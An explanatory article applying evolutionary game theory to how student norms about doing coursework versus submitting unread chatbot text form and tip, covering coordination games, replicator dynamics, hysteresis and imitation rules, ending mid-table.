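# How Norms Form and Tip in Finite Student Populations: An Evolutionary Game Theory Account

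## Student norms as a coordination game

A social norm is a behaviour that each member of a group prefers to follow as long as most others follow it. Evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics, describes how such behaviours spread, persist and disappear. It began in biology in the 1970s with John Maynard Smith and George Price, who modelled how an organism's reproductive success depends on what the rest of its population does. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) describe both this biological version and a cultural one, in which people copy those who are doing better than they are. A successful behaviour can therefore spread without anyone analysing the situation.

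Suppose students in a class have to solve a problem and then write a reflection on how they approached it. Some do the assignment as intended (R, for responsible). Others take a shortcut (O, for opportunistic), such as handing in chatbot text they have barely read.

Each choice is plausibly more rewarding when classmates make it too. A student who does the work among others who do it can compare drafts and has something to talk about in the seminar, while a classmate who alone takes the shortcut looks like a free rider. When nearly everyone takes the shortcut, nobody objects to it, and a student who spends the weekend on the reflection may feel naive. Ogbo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Modelling of Ethical AI Use in Higher Education*, combine these pressures into one "legitimacy cost", which a student incurs by behaving differently from a peer. They cite earlier studies in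 which students' impressions of what their peers did, and of what counted as legitimate, often mattered more than the formal rules.

### What makes a behaviour a norm

*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) defines norms as patterns of behaviour that are self-enforcing within a group. People conform, expect one another to conform, and want to conform because they expect others to. A norm need not be good under this definition, and Young's examples include duelling and foot binding. Habitual shortcut-taking therefore qualifies as easily as habitual honest work.

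Several mechanisms can hold a norm in place. The simplest is coordination, as with the meanings of words, where people who deviate fail to communicate, so no one needs to punish them. Social pressure works through disapproval, ostracism or loss of status. Some norms survive because following them signals something about a person, such as group membership or general reliability. People also often follow a common practice because it is a convenient guide. Young's example of this is retirement at 65 in the United States. A change in the law in the early 1960s made the expected benefits about the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65, yet retirements still bunched at 65 well into the 1990s. Young thinks most norms rest on a mixture of these mechanisms, and all of them could operate in one classroom at once.

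Other writers define norms more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) separates conventions, which it is in everyone's immediate interest to follow once others do, from social norms, which usually require people to give up some immediate advantage. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people comply with a social norm when they believe that enough others comply and that enough others expect them to. Either belief can be wrong. Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn (2023), in *Norm Dynamics*, discuss "pluralistic ignorance", in which people misjudge what others believe; a class might take shortcuts while most of its members privately disapprove. Young's wider definition suits the mathematics because the equations include only the feedback from the group to the individual. As a result, a class whose members sincerely approve of shortcuts looks the same in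 the model as one whose members take them because they misjudge what their classmates believe.

### Games, best replies and equilibria

In game theory a *player* is anyone whose decision affects the outcome, a *strategy* is one of the options open to a player, and a *payoff* is a number that sums up everything the player cares about in an outcome. For students that may include marks, effort and the opinion of friends. A *payoff matrix* lists the payoffs for every combination of strategies. With two strategies, A and B, it has four entries, each giving the payoff to the player who chose the row:

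| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| **A earns** | a | b |
| **B earns** | c | d |

A *best reply* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so no one gains by changing alone.

Some games between students leave no room for rival norms. Easley and Kleinberg's textbook chapter *Games* describes two students who share a presentation and also sit separate exams, but have time to prepare for only one. If both work on the presentation, each averages 90. If both study for the exam, each averages 88. If they choose differently, the one who studies for the exam averages 92 and the other 86. Studying for the exam is better whatever the partner does (92 against 90, or 88 against 86), so the only equilibrium is for both to study for it,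 and each averages 88 instead of the 90 they could have had. Shared expectations cannot change this if the students care only about those averages.

In a *coordination game* with two behaviours, each is the best reply to itself. In the matrix this means a > c and d > b, so a player does best by matching the other player. Everyone playing A and everyone playing B are both equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one a group will reach. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, adds that an equilibrium becomes a norm only when it is customary. Two people who happen to split a dollar 43 to 57 are in equilibrium, but only the fifty-fifty split is a norm.

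Whether shortcut-taking is a coordination game or a dilemma like the one about the presentation depends on how much students mind acting differently from their classmates. According to Bicchieri, a norm can turn a dilemma into a coordination game because people who expect others to cooperate, and feel that others are entitled to expect the same of them, no longer find it attractive to exploit a cooperator. Conversely, the coordination game can become a dilemma if students stop caring what their classmates do.

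### The classroom game

A single example with fixed numbers makes the later results easy to check. Students meet in pairs, and each earns the following:

| | against R | against O |
|---|---|---|
| **R earns** | r | r − 1 |
| **O earns** | 0 | 2 |

Here r is the reward in marks for meaningful reflection, in the same units as the other payoffs. The numbers are illustrative values from Ogbo and colleagues' model of student AI use, not measurements of students. In that model, R also brings a learning benefit of 1 and requires effort that subtracts 1. These cancel, so each student receives r when R meets R. In a mismatch, the R student loses one unit and the O student loses two.

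A norm is an equilibrium if a student would earn less by switching while everyone else follows it. In an all-R class, a student earns r by staying with R and 0 by switching to O, so R is an equilibrium when r is above 0. In an all-O class, a student earns 2 by staying and r − 1 by switching, so O is an equilibrium when r is below 3. Both norms are therefore equilibria when r is between 0 and 3. Outside that range, one behaviour is better whatever the others do.

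The peer effects produce this wide range. If there were no penalty for being out of step, students would get r from R and 2 from O regardless of what their classmates chose. Every student would pick the larger payoff, and the class would switch at r = 2 whatever its history.

Within the range, there are two ways to rank the norms. A norm is *payoff-dominant* if everybody earns more under it than under the other. In the classroom game, R is payoff-dominant above r = 2 and O below it. A norm is *risk-dominant* if it needs the smaller share of followers to start spreading. In a two-strategy game, this is equivalent to being the better choice for someone who thinks a partner is equally likely to play either strategy. For strategy A, the condition is a + b > c + d. For R, it is 2r − 1 > 2, or r > 1.5.

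Payoff dominance and risk dominance can favour different norms. When r = 1.8, an all-O class earns 2 per student and an all-R class only 1.8, so O is payoff-dominant. But a student who gives even odds to meeting either type expects (1.8 + 0.8)/2 = 1.3 from R and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 from O, so R is risk-dominant. In a large class, R gives the higher payoff once more than 40 per cent of students choose R; at exactly 40 per cent, both choices earn 1.2. A student who switches by mistake also loses more in an all-R class (1.8) than in an all-O class (1.2).

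| Reward r | Equilibria | Payoff-dominant | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | O only | – | – |
| 0 to 1.5 | R and O | O | O |
| 1.5 to 2 | R and O | O | R |
| 2 to 3 | R and O | R | R |
| above 3 | R only | – | – |

The stag hunt is the standard illustration of the conflict. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters have lost sight of each other. Each would rather share a stag than have a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag gets nothing if the other has gone after a hare. Hunting the stag is payoff-dominant, but hunting the hare is risk-dominant if a hare is valuable enough.

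A currency example in Young's 2007 article explains why R becomes risk-dominant at a lower reward than payoff dominance requires. A commodity can have value as money, which depends on others accepting it, and as jewellery, which does not. Risk dominance gives the jewellery value double weight. In the classroom game, R brings r − 1 whatever the partner does and one more unit if the partner also plays R, whereas O brings 2 if the partner also plays O and nothing otherwise. Raising r therefore increases only the part of R's payoff that does not depend on the partner, which is the part risk dominance counts twice.

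Payoff dominance here depends only on how students themselves value the outcomes. A teacher may have good reasons to prefer an all-R class at r = 1.8, even though its students earn lower payoffs.

### Why the size of the cohort matters

The replicator equation, the classical equation of evolutionary game theory, tracks the share of a population that uses each behaviour. It treats that share as a smooth quantity with a fixed direction of change. As Traulsen and Hauert explain, the equation describes an infinitely large population, in which chance averages out. One student, however, makes up 5 per cent of a seminar of 20 and half a per cent of a lecture course of 200.

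Chance affects how norms spread because students see only some of their classmates and sometimes copy one who is doing worse. In Traulsen and Hauert's approximation for large populations, random fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the population size, so a class of 20 fluctuates about three times as much as a class of 200. They also simulated populations of 100 and 10,000 in which 20 per cent began with a behaviour that always had a higher payoff. The behaviour spread in both populations, but separate runs soon diverged widely in the smaller one and stayed close together in the larger one.

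In a coordination game, such fluctuations can decide which norm a class adopts. At r = 1.8, the 40 per cent needed to make R worthwhile is about eight students in a class of 20 and about eighty in a class of 200. A run of lucky imitations might produce eight, but is much less likely to produce eighty.

Both classroom norms are *strict* equilibria when r lies between 0 and 3, meaning that anyone who deviates alone does worse. Strict equilibria are always stable in an infinite population, but chance can drive a finite one away from them (Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof, 2006, *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*). The usual test of stability is whether a behaviour is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", roughly one that a rare alternative cannot displace once everyone has adopted it. According to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), passing this test is neither necessary nor sufficient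 for stability in small populations.

Class size also has a small effect on payoffs because students do not meet themselves. In an evenly split class of 20, an R student has nine R classmates out of 19 and an O student has ten. At r = 1.5, where R and O would earn the same in an evenly split infinite class, R earns about 0.97 and O about 0.95. In a class of 200, the gap is a tenth as large.

The infinite-population theory can still be useful for a cohort of 200. Traulsen and Hauert recover its predictions when the product of population size and the strength with which payoffs guide copying is large. A big class may therefore follow the replicator equation quite closely if its students respond sharply to success, but it will not if they copy almost at random.

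Apart from luck, one person's influence can also matter more in a small group. Young generally assumes a population large enough that one person's actions barely matter, but makes an exception for close-knit groups such as villages and small professional organisations, where a prominent individual may steer everyone towards a new norm fairly quickly. A well-regarded student in a seminar of 20 could plausibly do the same. The classroom game has no prominent individual because all its students are alike.

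### Three meanings of "threshold"

Writers on norms use the word "threshold" for three different quantities, so readers can easily mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

A behaviour spreads when the share of the population using it is above the *tipping share*, x*, and shrinks when that share is below x*. For R at r = 1.8, the tipping share is the 40 per cent calculated above. The replicator equation gives a general formula for x*.

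An *incentive threshold* is a value of the reward r at which the predicted outcome changes. Ogbo and colleagues report a "critical threshold" at r ≈ 1.5, where responsible use with meaningful reflection begins to take over in their simulated cohort of 100. This threshold is a reward level, not the number of students who must change. The classroom game has several incentive thresholds. R becomes an equilibrium at r = 0, risk-dominant at 1.5 and payoff-dominant at 2, and O stops being an equilibrium at 3.

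*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a *personal threshold* as the number or proportion of others who must act before a given person does. Its examples include going to college and walking out of a boring lecture. To show how much the exact mix of thresholds matters, Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 were replaced by someone with threshold 2, only the first person would riot, although the two crowds are almost identical. An observer who attributed the different outcomes to the crowds' attitudes would be wrong, and a lecturer could make the same mistake when comparing this year's class with last year's.

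The quantities are easily confused partly because they are linked. Raising r lowers the tipping share for R, from two thirds at r = 1 to one half at r = 1.5 and one third at r = 2. Because all students in the classroom game have the same payoffs, those in a large class also have the same personal threshold, equal to the tipping share. Two classes that start alike can diverge only through chance in who copies whom. People in Granovetter's crowd have different thresholds, and chance plays no part once those thresholds are fixed.

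## Replicator dynamics and the tipping share

In the replicator equation, behaviours with above-average payoffs spread at the expense of the rest. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation to game theory in 1978, and Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it in 1983. According to *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003), the same equation had appeared earlier in population genetics and in work on chemical networks.

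Write xᵢ for the share of the population using behaviour i, πᵢ for the payoff to that behaviour, and π̄ for the average payoff in the whole population. The equation is

xᵢ' = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

where the prime means the rate of change over time. A behaviour's growth rate therefore equals the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average. Among students, the equation holds if they copy better-off classmates with a probability proportional to the gain. The unit of time is arbitrary because it depends on how often students reconsider what they do, so the equation gives directions and relative speeds but not a number of weeks.

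With only two behaviours, a single share describes the population. Let x be the share playing A. In the notation of the general payoff matrix, A earns ax + b(1 − x) on average and B earns cx + d(1 − x). A's advantage over the population average is (1 − x) times its advantage over B, which gives

x' = x(1 − x)[(a − b − c + d)x + b − d]

The factor x is the share of people already playing A, whom others can copy, and 1 − x is the share who could still switch. Their product is largest when the population is evenly split and falls to zero at both ends, so a behaviour changes slowly when it is very rare or nearly universal. The square bracket is the payoff gap between A and B, and its sign determines which of them grows. The term b − d is the gap facing the first person to try A when everyone else plays B, and a − b − c + d is how much the gap changes from an all-B population to an all-A one.

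### Deriving the tipping share

The share stops changing at x = 0, at x = 1, and wherever the bracket is zero. Setting the bracket to zero gives

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d)

In a coordination game a > c and d > b, so x* lies between 0 and 1. A person who switches from B to A while everyone else stays with B loses d − b, and one who switches from A to B while everyone else stays with A loses a − c. The tipping share for A is the first loss divided by the sum of the two. It is below one half when the second loss is larger, which is the condition for A to be risk-dominant.

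At x*, both behaviours have the same payoff, so nobody has a reason to change. *Understanding Norm Change* (De, Nau and Gelfand, 2017) shows that this balance is unstable. If a few more people take up A, its payoff rises above B's and its share keeps growing. If a few people drop A, its payoff falls below B's and its share keeps shrinking. The population is stable when everyone plays A or everyone plays B, because a few people who switch get a lower payoff than the rest and their behaviour dies out.

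Because only a − c and d − b enter the equation, some rewards have no effect on the tipping share. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that adding the same amount to every payoff in a column leaves the dynamics unchanged. Suppose a teacher gives an extra mark to every student whose partner did the reflection properly. An all-R class becomes better off, perhaps enough to make R payoff-dominant, but x* does not change because a student's own choice doesn't affect whether they get the mark.

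### The four cases

The signs of the two differences produce four kinds of game:

| Case | Payoffs | Movement of the share | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | a > c and b > d, or both reversed | towards the better behaviour from any mixture | one |
| Bistability | a > c and d > b | away from x*, towards one end or the other | two |
| Coexistence | a < c and b > d | towards x* from both sides | none |
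| Neutrality | a = c and b = d | none | none |

Under dominance, the starting share affects only how long the takeover lasts.

In the coexistence case, x* also lies between 0 and 1, but it is a stable mixture rather than a tipping share. Suppose the shortcut is copying a classmate's draft, which works well while most classmates write drafts and badly when nobody does. Diligent students get 2 against each other and 1 against copiers, while copiers get 3 against diligent students and 0 against each other. The formula gives x* = 1/2. Copying has the higher payoff when more than half the class is diligent, and diligence has the higher payoff when less than half is, so the class settles at an even mixture. Neither behaviour can become a norm, because each is most attractive when it is rare.

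Neutrality requires strategies to have exactly equal payoffs, so it rarely matters in an infinite population. In a finite population, it is useful for showing the effect of chance alone.

Only bistability gives two norms with a tipping share between them. The classroom game is bistable for r between 0 and 3 and has a dominant behaviour outside that range. It cannot produce coexistence, which requires both differences to be negative, because the two differences, r and 3 − r, add up to 3.

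### Two cohorts on either side of the line

With the classroom payoffs, a = r, b = r − 1, c = 0 and d = 2. The equation for the share playing R becomes

x' = x(1 − x)(3x + r − 3)

and the tipping share is x* = 1 − r/3, which gives the familiar two thirds at r = 1, one half at r = 1.5 and one third at r = 2. The 3 in front of x combines two peer effects: meeting an R student instead of an O student raises the payoff to R by one unit and lowers the payoff to O by two.

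At r = 1.8 the tipping share is 40 per cent. Take two lecture courses of 200 students, one starting with 76 students who play R (38 per cent) and the other with 84 (42 per cent). Solving the equation gives these shares of R:

| Time | Starts at 38% | Starts at 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 42% |
| 2 | 32% | 49% |
| 4 | 16% | 76% |
| 6 | 3% | 98% |

A difference of eight students grows into a difference of nearly the whole class, but slowly at first. Close to x* the payoff gap is tiny, and the distance from x* doubles only about once per unit of time, so a lecturer who looked in early would see two fairly similar classes.

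The formula also gives the reward that a particular class needs. A cohort starting with a share x₀ of R students moves towards R if r is above 3(1 − x₀), which is 2.7 for a cohort starting at 10 per cent and 0.75 for one starting at 75 per cent. If every new intake starts at 45 per cent, a small change in r can reverse the outcome. At r = 1.6 the tipping share is 46.7 per cent and each intake ends up taking shortcuts. At r = 1.7 it is 43.3 per cent, only about three percentage points lower, and each intake ends up doing the work. In this deterministic model, r = 1.5 is the turning point only for a class that starts evenly split. The threshold near 1.5 in Ogbo and colleagues' simulations must have another cause, since their model also includes chance and experimentation.

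### Raising and lowering the reward

Now suppose that the reward r changes slowly while the same cohort adjusts to it. The cohort begins at r = 1 with nearly everyone playing O and a few students playing R. As r rises to 2, the tipping share falls from two thirds to one third, but R is still far too rare to spread. Even at r = 2.9, R spreads only if more than 3 per cent of the class play it. At r = 3 the tipping share reaches zero and the O norm becomes unstable. Above that value, R has the higher payoff even for a student who is the only one playing it, and R takes over.

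When the reward is lowered again, the change reverses at a lower reward than the one that caused it. At r = 2 the cohort is nearly all R, far above the tipping share, and it is still above that share at r = 0.5, where x* is 83 per cent. O starts to gain only when r falls below 0. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. The class loses the R norm at a reward of 0 but needs a reward of 3 to restore it. Between those values, the current reward alone is not enough to predict what the class does. Models of tax compliance contain similar hysteresis loops.

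The tipping share moves smoothly throughout, by ten percentage points for every 0.3 of reward. Behaviour jumps because no mixture of the two norms is stable, so a class that leaves one norm goes all the way to the other. Each threshold is a *transcritical bifurcation*, in which two resting points meet and exchange stability. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, find the same kind of bifurcation in a model where the payoffs themselves depend on how many people cooperate. Full cooperation loses its stability once the temptation to defect exceeds the payoff from mutual cooperation. In one of their settings, however, the population then falls only to an even mixture of cooperators and defectors, which is stable in that model, so a jump need not lead to the opposite norm.

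The distance between the two thresholds depends on how much students lose by not matching their classmates. If both mismatch penalties in the classroom game were half as large, the bistable range would shrink to between r = 1 and r = 2.5.

De and colleagues study this relationship in a model where a person who fails to match others loses a fraction of the payoff, called the "need for coordination". Suppose an old norm pays 4 and a new one pays 5. The old norm survives if the fraction is at least a fifth. If the fraction is one half, the new norm spreads only after a third of the population has adopted it. Below a fifth, the new norm always wins, but a greater need for coordination slows its early growth. Once more than five ninths of the population has adopted the new norm, a greater need for coordination speeds up its growth.

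### Temporary incentives

If a norm survives the removal of the incentive that established it, a temporary reward may be enough, provided it lasts long enough. If a teacher raises the reward from r = 1 to 3.5 in a class with 5 per cent R, R reaches about 57 per cent after three units of time. The tipping share at r = 1 is two thirds, so if the teacher withdraws the extra reward at that point, the class slides back to O. After three and a half units, R has reached about 83 per cent, and the class continues to all-R even if the extra reward is then withdrawn.

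Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, propose a way to dislodge a norm without favouring its rival. They model a population locked into a wasteful technology when a better one exists, and add to the replicator equation a tendency to explore options with lower payoffs. A tax that scales down all payoffs has the same effect as more exploration, because it shrinks the payoff differences between the technologies. As the tax rises, some people drift away from the wasteful technology, until its stable state meets the unstable tipping point and both disappear. In their example, the wasteful technology's share drops from 69 to 15 per cent. After the tax is removed, the population settles on the better technology.

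The method does not select the better outcome in every game. In the classroom game, heavy exploration leaves a single mixture, which leans towards whichever behaviour has the higher payoff in an evenly split class. That behaviour is R only when r is above 1.5. Below that value, the method could turn an all-R class into an all-O one.

Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, find similar loops in games between two players who usually, but not always, choose the better option. Introducing taxes gradually and then removing them can leave both players better off than before. On some paths every small step benefits both, while on others one player loses at first and may demand compensation. But if players are near the point where a good equilibrium disappears, a small disturbance can push them off it, and restoring the original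 conditions does not bring them back. Wolpert and colleagues therefore suggest that a society may do well to stay away from such points, even if this lowers total payoffs.

Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, tested for hysteresis with 128 Purdue University undergraduates, who played in fixed groups of four for 60 rounds. Each player chose high or low effort, and high effort paid off only if all four chose it. The cost of effort started low, rose and then fell for half the groups, and started high, fell and then rose for the other half. When the cost first reached 0.5, the groups that had started with low costs achieved high effort 85 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for those that had started with high costs. When the cost returned to 0.5 after a period of lower costs, the groups that had started high achieved high effort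 69 per cent of the time.

These results support the central prediction, since the same cost produced very different behaviour depending on what had come before, but they do not fit a simple loop perfectly. The groups that started with low costs later went through a period in which high effort could not be worthwhile, so a simple loop would put them in the low-effort state when the cost fell back to 0.5. They still achieved high effort 56 per cent of the time, perhaps because they remembered that coordination had worked earlier. In the replicator equation, the past matters only through the current share, so a class that has lost a norm is no different from one that never had it.

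### Delay after a threshold

When the reward keeps changing, the jump can come well after the reward passes the threshold. Françoise, Piquet and Vidal (2007), in *Enhanced delay to Bifurcation*, analyse an equation that matches the classroom one after rescaling. Suppose 1 per cent of a class plays R at r = 2 and the reward rises by 0.1 per unit of time. R's share falls to about 0.007 per cent at r = 3 and returns to 1 per cent only near r = 4. Raising the reward more slowly would not make the change happen at a lower reward, because R would become even rarer before it began to recover.

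Françoise and colleagues also let the parameter respond to behaviour. The classroom equivalent is a department that cuts the reward while most students play R and raises it while most play O. The class then swings between the norms, and the reward moves further beyond the thresholds with each swing.

A real cohort could not follow these paths exactly. In a class of 200, a share of 0.007 per cent is about a hundredth of a student. The last R student would have given up long before r reached 3, leaving nobody to start the recovery.

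### What the equation leaves out

Under the replicator equation, a behaviour that nobody uses can never appear, because the right-hand side is zero when x = 0. An all-O class would stay all-O at r = 5, even though any student who tried R would gain by it. Traulsen and Hauert note that this is true of imitation but not of all learning. People who work out the best reply to their situation can adopt a behaviour they have never seen anyone use.

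A common remedy is to add a term for people who switch regardless of payoffs. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* includes such a term for two behaviours. In the classroom game it gives

x' = x(1 − x)(3x + r − 3) + m(1 − 2x)

where m is the rate at which students of each type switch spontaneously. Even a small m changes the thresholds noticeably. If 1 per cent of each type switch per unit of time, the O norm disappears at r ≈ 2.66 instead of 3, and the R norm at r ≈ 0.34 instead of 0. Neither norm is now quite universal, since each always contains a few students who have just switched. If m exceeds 0.375, the class has only one stable mixture at any reward, and hysteresis vanishes.

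The replicator equation also leaves out chance. Sandholm (2014), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, describes differential equations as good approximations to the behaviour of large populations over finite time spans. Chance matters most near the tipping share, and the cohort that started with 76 R students was only four short of it. Hofbauer and Sigmund mention that x can also stand for an average over many populations, but this reading is awkward when there are two norms. If half of all classes settle on R and half on O, the average share of R is 50 per cent, although no class has that share.

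The payoffs in the equation also hold only if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In a class at r = 2.2 where 20 per cent play R, random meetings give R a payoff of 1.4 and O a payoff of 1.6, so R declines. If the R students worked only with one another, they would earn 2.2 each and the O students 2, so R would have the higher payoff however few students played it.

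## Rules by which students copy one another

The replicator equation describes how a class changes as a whole, but not how each student decides. An *updating rule* specifies when a student reconsiders, what the student can see at that moment, and how likely the student is to switch. In a large class, many updating rules lead to the replicator equation or something close to it. They differ in how often students move in the wrong direction, which matters a good deal in a seminar of 20.

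### From copying to the replicator equation

The economist Karl Schlag studied a rule called *proportional imitation*. A student looks at one classmate, chosen at random, and compares payoffs. If the classmate behaves differently and earns more, the student switches with probability

p = λ(π_other − π_own)

and otherwise changes nothing. The constant λ has to be small enough to keep p at or below 1. In the classroom game at r = 1.8, the largest possible gap is 1.8, so λ cannot exceed about 0.56.

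Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño (2026), in *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback*, use this rule for taxpayers who may copy tax evaders and derive the replicator equation from it in four steps. The same steps work for a class of N students in which a share x plays R. Let D be R's payoff minus O's payoff.

1. **Revision.** Each student reconsiders at random moments, on average once per unit of time. In a short interval h, about N(1 − x)h students playing O do so, and about Nxh students playing R.
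2. **Meeting.** An O student who reconsiders looks at an R student with probability x, and an R student looks at an O student with probability 1 − x. Both kinds of meeting therefore happen equally often, about Nx(1 − x)h times.
3. **Switching.** If D is positive, each O student in such a meeting switches with probability λD, and no R student switches. If D is negative, only R students switch, with probability −λD. In both cases R's expected net gain is λNx(1 − x)Dh students.
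4. **Large N.** Dividing by N and h gives x' = λx(1 − x)D. A single switch changes x by only 1/N, so in a large class the luck of individual meetings averages out and leaves fluctuations of order 1/√N.

Since D = 3x + r − 3, this is the classroom equation with λ setting the speed. At λ = 0.5, one unit of time in that equation corresponds to two revisions per student, so the cohort that went from 42 to 98 per cent R in six units would need about twelve revisions each.

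The steps assume that students know the average payoff to each behaviour. If they see only how a classmate's latest assignment went, they may switch to the behaviour that is worse on average. At r = 1.8, for example, an R student who has just got 0.8 from working with an O student may look at an O student who got 2 from working with another O student, and switch even if R has the higher average payoff. Because the chance of switching is proportional to the gap in payoffs, these mistakes make the path noisier but cancel out in the average drift, which is still λx(1 − x)D.

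As Meacci and colleagues report, Schlag compared all rules that use only a person's own payoff and that of one other person. Proportional rules are the ones that raise the population's expected payoff in every situation. This guarantee holds when payoffs stay fixed while people copy. In a game, payoffs change as people switch, and copying can leave everyone worse off. For the students who had to choose between a presentation and an exam, copying would lower the average from 90 to 88.

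Other kinds of copying produce the same drift. Sandholm's *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* describes two such rules. Under the first, a student is more likely to switch the higher the classmate's payoff, whatever the student's own. Under the second, a student is more likely to switch the more dissatisfied they are, however well the classmate is doing. Both rules give the replicator equation in a large population, but over a very long time they can favour opposite norms.

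Under a cruder rule, "imitate the better", a student switches whenever the classmate earns more, however small the difference. The share of R rises at the rate x(1 − x) if D is positive and falls at that rate if D is negative. The tipping share is the same, but the share of R no longer changes slowly near it. The cohort that begins at 42 per cent reaches 98 per cent after about four revisions per student instead of twelve.

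### The Fermi rule

Neither rule allows a student who knows the average payoffs to copy a behaviour that does worse. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, include such errors by using a formula from statistical physics, the Fermi function. A student compares payoffs with one random classmate and copies that classmate with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(π_other − π_own)))

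where β is the imitation strength. With equal payoffs the chance is one half. It rises towards 1 if the classmate earns much more and falls towards 0 if the classmate earns much less, without ever quite reaching either.

The drift follows from the same count of meetings. O students look at R students as often as the reverse, so R's average gain is x(1 − x) times the difference between the two switching probabilities. That difference is tanh(βD/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The two probabilities also add up to 1, so the total amount of switching, which determines the size of the random fluctuations, depends only on x. For a fairly large class this gives

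x' = x(1 − x) tanh(βD/2) + √(x(1 − x)/N) ξ

where ξ is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of one.

When β is small, tanh(βD/2) is close to βD/2, so the drift is approximately that of the replicator equation with λ = β/2. When β is very large, the drift is close to that of "imitate the better". Since tanh(βD/2) is zero exactly where D is zero, β has no effect on the tipping share, only on how fast a class moves away from it and how reliably the class moves towards the behaviour with the higher payoff.

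### What β means for students

Each extra unit of payoff multiplies the odds of copying by e^β. In an evenly split class at r = 1.8, R earns 0.3 more than O. The chance that a student copies a classmate who plays the other behaviour is then:

| β | O student copies R | R student copies O |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 5 | 82% | 18% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% |

A low β can mean that students care little about the difference in payoffs, or that they cannot see it. If students keep their marks private and learn only in the final exam how a shortcut has hurt them, they have little information for choosing whom to copy. Quick and public feedback would plausibly raise β. Some of the noise may also come from the difficulty of judging payoffs. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* reports an experiment on coordination games in which small errors in valuing the options accounted for about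 half of the noise in people's choices. How often students reconsider is separate from β and sets the unit of time.

A value of β can't be interpreted without the units of the payoffs. If a teacher counts marks out of 100 instead of 10, the same students have a β one tenth as large. Published values also depend on whether payoffs are totals or averages. Traulsen and colleagues add up each person's payoffs from encounters with everyone else, so their β of 0.1 in a population of 20 corresponds to 1.9 in the classroom game, where payoffs are averages over 19 classmates.

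### The Moran and Wright–Fisher processes

Two older rules come from population genetics. One is the *Moran process*, in which each person has a fitness that depends on their payoff. At every step, one person is chosen at random to be copied, with probability proportional to fitness, and another to be replaced, with equal probability for all. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton, 2026) uses this process to study queues. In one example, students look for a free seat in a library with several floors, and the best floor to try first depends on where everyone else starts.

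In a class, replacement means that a randomly chosen student drops their own behaviour and adopts another student's. Students have to notice success across the whole class, which is a wider view than the earlier rules require. The drift is x(1 − x)(f_R − f_O)/f̄, where f_R and f_O are the fitnesses of the two behaviours and f̄ is the average fitness.

Some models set fitness to 1 − w + wπ, where w plays the role of β. Fitness cannot be negative, so w has an upper limit when some payoffs are negative, as R's payoff against O is when r is below 1. Traulsen and Hauert point out that the exponential form, exp(βπ), avoids this problem. With exponential fitness, the chance of losing an R student at any step, divided by the chance of gaining one, is exp(−βD). The Fermi rule gives the same ratio. This ratio determines how likely a behaviour is to spread from one student to the whole class, so that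 probability is the same under both rules, even though they describe copying differently.

The *Wright–Fisher process* replaces everyone at once. It suits a course with a new intake each year, in which every new student copies the behaviour of someone in last year's cohort and successful students are copied more often. The share of R can change a lot in one step, and a small class could in principle go from an even split to a single norm in one year.

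### Best reply with errors

Students need not copy anyone. A student who knows roughly how many classmates take shortcuts can choose the best reply to the current state of the class. The *logit* rule adds errors to this. A student who reconsiders chooses R with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βD)), so

x' = 1/(1 + exp(−βD)) − x

The exponential formula is the same as in the Fermi rule, but here it gives the probability that a student chooses R, whether or not the student has seen anyone else choose it.

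Best reply can therefore revive an extinct behaviour, while every imitation rule above requires at least one R student to copy. Under the logit rule with β = 1, 88 per cent of the students who reconsider in an all-O class at r = 5 would choose R. Real students probably fall between imitation and best reply, since a teacher can describe good work that nobody in the class is doing.

Errors of this kind also move the tipping share. At r = 1.8 and x = 0.4, both behaviours have the same payoff, so half of the students who reconsider choose R and its share rises. With β = 5, the actual tipping point is about 36 per cent. With β = 1, there is no tipping point, and the class settles at about 73 per cent R from any starting share. A class that follows the Fermi rule with the same β still has two possible norms.

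Sandholm compares three assumptions about errors: they are equally likely regardless of the payoff lost, they become exponentially rarer as the loss grows (logit), or their rarity depends on the square of the loss (probit). At r = 1.8, a student who errs alone loses less in an all-O class than in an all-R class. The logit rule with β = 5 then gives about one error in 400 decisions in the all-O class and about one in 8,000 in the all-R class. If errors had a constant probability, they would be equally common in both classes. The choice of assumption can therefore change which norm lasts longer.

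### The same cohort under different rules

The lecture course with 84 R students out of 200 at r = 1.8 is just above its tipping share, and R earns 0.06 more than O. If each student reconsiders once on average, the initial rates of switching are:

| Rule | From O to R | From R to O | Net gain for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation, λ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Imitate the better | 48.7 | 0 | 48.7 |
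| Fermi, β = 1 | 25.1 | 23.6 | 1.5 |
| Moran or Wright–Fisher, β = 1 | 50.4 | 47.5 | 2.9 |
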